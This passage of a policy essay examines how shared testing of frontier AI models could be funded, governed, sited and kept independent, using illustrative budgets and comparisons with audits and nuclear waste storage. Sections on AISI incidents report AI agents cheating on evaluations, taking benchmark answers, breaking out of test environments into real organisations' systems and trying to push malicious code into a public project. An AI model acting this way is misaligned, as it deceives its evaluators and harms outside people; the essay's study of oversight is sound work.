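- Building shared testing equipment and software. Developers would pay for this, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks.
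- Carrying out the evaluations. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do this. The examples they give are the research organisation RAND, for national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for civil rights.

Standards are probably the cheapest of the three because they need experts and meetings but little computing power, so funding them without industry money should be affordable. The proposal is less definite about who would pay for the evaluations, which are the work most like the audits that went wrong in Gujarat.

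A developer could also influence the results by helping to build the equipment, such as a simulated network. It would know a good deal about the test, and might train its model to do well on it or argue against including a task the model handled badly. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that companies lend technical staff for this work. An independent owner could reduce the risk by adding tasks that developers have not seen, as Hassabis suggested for his standards body.

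They also want each company to commit to funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, including access to models it uses only internally. Companies now mostly decide on access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so even a well-funded evaluator could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. If money and access were in one contract, a company could not quietly withdraw either.

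This kind of linkage has a reasonable chance of working, because a developer controls both its money and its models and can meet the condition by itself. But a company willing to break the agreement openly would lose little beyond its reputation, unless a law also barred it from releasing the model.

### Pressure from the government

Public money makes an evaluator dependent on politicians instead. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former officials who said that staff at CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre had also stopped publishing its AI safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

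Critics fear that the White House could tone down or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Companies could then influence a publicly funded tester through politics without paying it anything. The administration could also put pressure on the tester to act against a company it had fallen out with.

Other people told the AP that working closely with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and no permanent director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

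The account of the reporting arrangement comes from two anonymous sources, and the AP did not report that anyone had changed a test result. But outsiders are much less able to tell whether anyone has while the centre is not publishing. In American car safety tests, by contrast, the government crashes the cars and shares the data with the public, so anyone can see if a dangerous model gets a good score.

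A law could require CAISSI to publish at least a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, with a confidential version for material that would help an attacker. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer and classified details for the government. They want these levels settled from the start because officials tend to classify more and more without a set limit.

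Some of Gujarat's reforms also protect against political pressure. J-PAL points out that when software assigns the auditors, neither the regulator nor the plant can choose them. A minister therefore could not arrange a friendly auditor for a particular factory.

### Which safeguards have been tested

| Safeguard | Evidence | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined company does not choose its examiner | Experiment, as part of a package | No | No |
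| Fixed pay from a central pool | Experiment, as part of a package | No | No |
| Random, independent rechecks | Experiment, as part of a package | None announced | On request, not random |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Timing within the experiment | None announced | No |
| Licence that the government can revoke | Weak, since Gujarat's old rules had one | No | Yes |
| Public majority on the board | Analogy with FINRA | Not applicable | Not applicable |
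| No industry money for standards | Argument and analogy | No, companies write their own | Government sets minimum requirements |

Neither the accord nor the bill includes the combination that worked in Gujarat. The companies' planned Standards Authority could still adopt it, for example by randomly assigning the auditors it accredits and paying them from a common fund.

Even the experimental evidence should be applied with care, because the two markets are so different. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so no single plant mattered much to the system. With only a few developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would often produce the same pairs, and one large company could threaten the whole pool by refusing to pay. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so they probably need assignments of more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues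 suggest for complicated fields such as financial auditing.

AI testing would, however, suit a similar experiment. An independent funder could have two evaluators run the same tests on identical copies of a model, with the developer paying one and a common pool paying the other. Comparing their reports over many models would show how much the source of the money mattered. The evaluators would probably behave better if they knew about the comparison, so the funder would have to recheck the results without telling them beforehand, as the researchers did with Gujarat's old-rules plants.

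## A shared testing facility for frontier AI models

Nobody has yet built a testing facility that rival AI developers pay for together. The nearest equivalents are the publicly funded AISI and CAISI (now CAISSI).

### Testing at the end of 2026

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five American developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release, and staff from other agencies can take part, NIST says.

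By that month CAISI had completed its 40-odd evaluations on $10 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would raise this to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what the work would cost. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same lawmakers that the centre struggles to recruit because experts could earn far more in industry.

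AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models in the summer listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

AISI has also had to keep building harder simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to break into, and another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower. A third network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

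Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a separate channel for testing. It gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, a leading role in designing classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the agency's director decides which models count as "covered". Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

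The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not publish the details or say when companies would start using it, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

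Since 2023 the European Union and national governments have shared the cost, about €220 million, of four networks of test sites for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. A small company can try a farm robot at one of these sites in realistic conditions, often at a reduced price. The sites were not meant for frontier models with their safeguards removed, and the European Commission's AI Office has separate legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. But the networks show that several governments can fund one programme and spread the work over many places, which may suit AI testing better than a single large building.

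### What the money buys, and where the danger lies

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 15.4 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra was slower and typically cost $429, according to Help Net Security. The 12 completed runs of the newer model and 11 of the older one cost roughly $7,000 in model use.

Suppose ten specialists spent the five months building the network, at $300,000 a year each including overheads (both figures are invented). Their work would have cost $1.25 million, so model use would have added about 0.5 per cent.

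Computing could become a larger expense. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing on each attempt. In its earlier cyber tasks, AISI stopped a model after it had used 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), whereas a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Even if the $7,000 for computing grew a hundredfold, it would still be less than the hypothetical wage bill.

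Each new model also creates work after the runs have finished. In July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so staff have to check how a model completed its tasks as well as count how many it completed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a close reading of OpenAI's policy proposals, written for an American think tank. Khan expects expert staff and classified computing to be the main constraints on a $100 million testing centre, because running a model costs far less than training one.

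The Zero Energy report also describes a small mistake that made a test result less informative. An error in the network's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords. Nobody therefore knows whether the models would have got in from the intended starting point. AISI had switched off internet access, so the mistake put no outsiders at risk. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

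The July test with open internet access was more dangerous. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI disclosed that two models had exploited weaknesses in its own test environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gone from outside companies' test environments into the systems of real organisations. The incidents happened at a developer, at private contractors and at a government institute, so a new owner would not make testing safe. The danger depends more on what the test machines can connect to, how carefully staff set them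 up and whether anyone is watching during the run.

Test records need protection too. The OpenAI models worked out new techniques on Zero Energy, and a full log of how they did it could help an attacker even if the models never left their developer's computers.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A repository and a testing facility both have high fixed costs that several users can share. Posiva removes a hazard from the surface when it buries a canister, but a tested model stays where it was, and its developer can make as many copies as it likes.

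Other developers may also match it soon. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of the two Astra models during 2027. Testing a closed model can therefore give defenders some months of warning, but only if the results arrive quickly.

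Delay has different consequences for nuclear waste storage and AI testing. American spent nuclear fuel has sat in pools and casks for decades, at great expense but with little physical harm. If an AI testing facility closes for two months, developers may release several models untested, and reopening the facility does not undo those releases.

AISI's measurements show how quickly tests go out of date. The institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. A test network four times as demanding as current models can handle would be out of date after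 two doublings, or about nine months. If staff took five months to build it, it would be useful for a little over four.

Distance matters much less for a model than for spent fuel. An evaluator with black-box access can send requests from another continent, so a testing facility could consist largely of staff and software. It needs a guarded building mainly for work with the weights or with secret information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well, the building could be even smaller.

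A shared testing facility would have few payers, but so do the spent fuel repositories in Canada, where four owners of the fuel share the cost, and Finland, where two do. AI developers, however, are direct rivals, and one may gain if a test delays another's product. They also get less for their money, because a power company that pays for disposal eventually gets rid of its waste, while a developer that pays for a test still has the model and is still responsible for what it does.

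### A budget for five developers

Suppose five developers share a facility that costs $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte has in mind for CAISI. They split $60 million equally to pay for core staff, secure rooms, classified computing and the constant rebuilding of tests. They divide the other $40 million, which pays for work on particular models, according to how much each developer uses the facility. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and based on 100 tests a year.

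| Developer | Share of tests | Equal part | Part by use | Total bill | Bill per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 12 | 14 | 26 | 0.74 |
| B | 25% | 12 | 10 | 22 | 0.88 |
| C | 20% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1.00 |
| D | 15% | 12 | 6 | 18 | 1.20 |
| E | 5% | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2.80 |

All five bills are within the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie expected their fund to raise from each company. But E runs 5% of the tests and pays 14% of the cost. If E had revenue of $200 million, it would spend 7% of that on its bill, while A would spend about 0.13% if it had revenue of $20 billion.

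E would probably leave a voluntary scheme. It would have no reason to leave if its only alternative were to build the same facility alone, for about $62 million, but a small developer would more likely hire a private evaluator, perhaps for $5 million, or skip the tests.

The others could halve E's equal part and share the remaining $6 million among themselves. A to E would then pay $27.5, $23.5, $21.5, $19.5 and $8 million respectively. A's bill would rise by less than 6%, and E's would fall by 43%. E would still pay more than the private evaluator charges, so the law would have to require E to take part, or taxpayers would have to cover the difference.

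Splitting the whole budget by use would cut E's bill to $5 million and raise A's to $35 million, but it would discourage testing, because each extra test would cost a developer about $1 million instead of $400,000.

For some models, no developer pays for testing. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. The public has as much interest in such findings as in those about an American model, but charging Moonshot's competitors for the work would be hard to justify. Ten such tests a year at $400,000 each would cost $4 million, which a government could pay.

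### A reserve and a rule for newcomers

The facility should be able to spend its income without a yearly vote, given what happened to the Nuclear Waste Fund. The developers could pay in advance into an account outside the government's budget, and an independent trustee could release the money for a narrow list of purposes.

If each developer deposited half a year's bill at the start, the reserve would be $50 million. If A then withdrew and stopped submitting models, the facility would save the $14 million a year it had spent on A's tests but lose A's $12 million a year towards fixed costs, which the reserve could cover for about four years. If the facility kept testing A's models without payment because the public still needed the results, the gap would be $26 million a year and the reserve would last just under two years. A company that left should lose its deposit, because refunding it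 would shrink the reserve when the others most needed it.

The reserve would also cover shortfalls when testing is interrupted. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and did not resume most of the work until the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the invented example, income from use would fall during such a pause, while fixed costs would continue at $5 million a month.

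Admitting a newcomer would be cheaper than at Olkiluoto. If a sixth company, F, joined and its tests added $2 million, the equal part paid by each company would fall from $12 million to $10 million. F would pay $12 million, including the cost of its tests, and each founder would save $2 million. F would owe little for past costs, because tests the founders paid for two years earlier would mostly be obsolete.

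Although the founders would save money, they might still refuse F because it competes with them. The trustee should therefore admit any developer that meets published conditions, at a published price. Khan warns that compulsory testing could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up just as it reaches the frontier, so the price could rise in steps. If F paid a third of its equal part in the first year and two-thirds in the second, it would owe about $3.3 million and then $6.7 million towards fixed costs, and the full $10 million from the third year.

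### What happens if the tests are late

An underfunded facility will fall behind, and the rules for release determine who suffers when it does. In June, OpenAI proposed one set of rules in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and say how they had responded.

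The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would then apply only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that developers could sell models that CAISI was too busy to examine.

The evaluator's budget limits how many models it can test. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year at an even rate, and the evaluator has three teams that each finish one model a month. The teams can test 36 models, so 14 go on sale without a completed test. If a budget cut removes one team, that number rises to 26, more than half, although the law has not changed. A developer that disliked the tests could therefore lobby for a smaller budget instead of repeal.

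If the law blocked release until the tests were complete, the same shortage would produce a queue. With three teams, 14 models would be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last of them would wait nearly five months. Developers would then want a larger budget for the evaluator, but the government could delay a company it disliked by keeping the evaluator short of staff.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that falls between these two rules. Their American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, MeriTalk reports, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

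| Rule | Must the developer submit? | Can the findings stop release? | If the evaluator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No | Developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | Generally, until the developer makes changes | Developer may release after the review period |
| Release only after testing | Yes | Depends on the law | Developer waits |

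Anthropic wants governments to enforce their power to block dangerous models with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That power alone does not determine what happens to a model whose testing is unfinished.

OpenAI's deadline serves the reasonable purpose of preventing an official from blocking a product indefinitely by doing nothing. Khan accepts that it's legitimate to avoid giving a single government censor that power. American merger law has a similar deadline. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days and can then proceed if the authorities have done nothing. But the authorities can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and they can still sue after the merger. OpenAI's version, as Khan describes it, doesn't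 allow for an extension.

Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extension would be more useful if it came with money. For example, a missed deadline could let the trustee spend from the reserve on an extra team or an accredited private evaluator. The people waiting could then help to meet the condition, which they could not do with the repository licence on which the American waste store depended. When the extension ended, a named official could decide whether to allow release, and publish the reasons.

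The default should probably also depend on whether a release can be reversed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took them offline. But a developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. It would make sense to let a late test delay an open model for longer than a closed one, even though the longer delay would be hardest on the companies with the least money to cover it.

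Testing has to influence decisions. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on what the administration did.

A rule that applies only at release also does not cover models that a company uses internally. OpenAI had not disclosed one of the two models involved in its July incident. Its own proposal would address part of this problem by having certified assessors periodically examine powerful internal models, whether or not a release was planned.

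### Where to put it

Government laboratories, such as the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, are the obvious place for tests that involve state secrets. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. But working in a government laboratory does not guarantee evaluators all the access they need. Khan notes that the agencies holding secret information about weapons and cyberattacks do not yet have workable arrangements for sharing it with CAISI. Clearances can also take many months and exclude most foreign experts, of whom the field has many.

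The Federation of American Scientists prefers to have federally funded research and development centres assess models against the standards, with government agencies making the final decision. These centres are independent organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. Several already have secure buildings and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money.

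The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already exist. The centres' independence would complicate a pooled fund, because developers who paid them directly would create the connection that the contracts prevent. The money would have to pass through the government or an independent trustee, who would choose the centre and the tests.

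If the evaluator brings its tests to the developer's own premises, the model weights, which are the most valuable item, never leave the developer's network. This is also the quickest arrangement to set up. But the developer owns the machines, so it could learn the tasks by watching the tests. The evaluator could limit this by bringing its own sealed equipment or by changing some tasks on every visit. The evaluator would still depend on the developer to provide the real model and all the promised access.

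A multinational site could give smaller countries access to results they could not obtain alone, but the events of 2026 make such a site look difficult. The June order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so a similar order could stop a multinational team from working even at an American site.

Britain's experience is also discouraging. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. AISI, citing Anthropic, said that month that nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October AISI was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue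 but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A treaty could guarantee access, but only if the United States signed it. In the meantime, governments can share testing methods without a joint facility. An international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July to work on common practice, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two countries can test a model together. Joint testing is easiest with open models, because no government can cut off a partner that has already downloaded the weights.

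Local consent should be a smaller problem than for a nuclear repository, but not a negligible one. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A testing facility needs far less electricity and land than those centres because it runs models that someone else has trained. It could occupy part of an existing laboratory or rent space in an existing data centre. Residents might still object to a building where people deliberately test dangerous software, and they would have a stronger case if the facility brought new power lines or stored dangerous biological material for laboratory tests.

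The software volunteer who refused the malicious code in July had no say in whether AISI ran its test, and no town council can consent on behalf of everyone whose computer is connected to the internet. A facility can strictly limit outside connections, quickly publish reports of accidents and set up a fund to compensate people it harms. These measures would help the volunteer more than a payment to the host town would.

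The four kinds of site can also work together. Routine tests could run remotely, tests that need the weights could take place at the developer's premises under an evaluator's control, and secret work could go to a government laboratory or research centre. This would reduce the amount of sensitive material in any one place. But it would require common procedures and someone with authority over all the sites, and each connection between them would need protection.

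### Objections to a central facility

The best defence against the theft of several companies' models at once is to keep model weights out of the facility unless a test requires them. For tests that do, the facility can hold one company's model at a time and erase it after the test.

Remote testing has its own risks, which Hurel and colleagues say include stolen passwords, access that continues after a test should have ended, and attempts to reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it.

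Relying on one facility also creates a single point of failure. AISI's pause lasted about two months, close to half the 4.7 months it had estimated for models' abilities to double. If every developer had needed AISI's approval, either releases would have stopped or models would have been released without that part of the testing. A shared test can also produce the same error for every developer. The setup error on Zero Energy affected every model that started from the same position, so more runs would not have shown what the models could do from outside.

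A second evaluator with different tests is good protection against both problems. Irregular, a private company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges based on real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports AISI's finding of a large improvement, and it came from tests that did not share the error in Zero Energy. AISI also arranged for its July incident to be reviewed by METR, a non-profit evaluator, though the two were still settling the review's scope when AISI disclosed the incident.

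The facility could reduce this variety if it became the only customer or the only employer. It might hire the best people from small evaluators, and developers that had already paid for its tests would be less willing to buy others. Fewer people would then look for dangers that the official tests missed. OpenAI makes a related argument in its proposal, which would let developers use private evaluators before or alongside CAISI.

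Khan is less convinced that a new private industry is necessary. Governments usually certify private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers. Direct government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. But Khan also warns against giving a new institution several untried tasks at once, which would be a risk for a facility that had to write standards, test every model and certify other testers.

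The facility can avoid choosing between these positions if it shares its equipment. At large telescopes, one organisation maintains the instrument and outside scientists apply for time on it. A testing facility could similarly maintain the secure rooms and simulated networks and let accredited evaluators bring their own methods. AISI already publishes much of its testing software for anyone to use, which makes it cheaper for a new evaluator to start.

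Outside evaluators would need money as well as access. Reserving $10 million of the $100 million budget for them could pay for 25 tests at $400,000 each, enough for a different team to repeat a quarter of the year's tests. The trustee could choose which tests to repeat without telling the developers or the facility's staff in advance.
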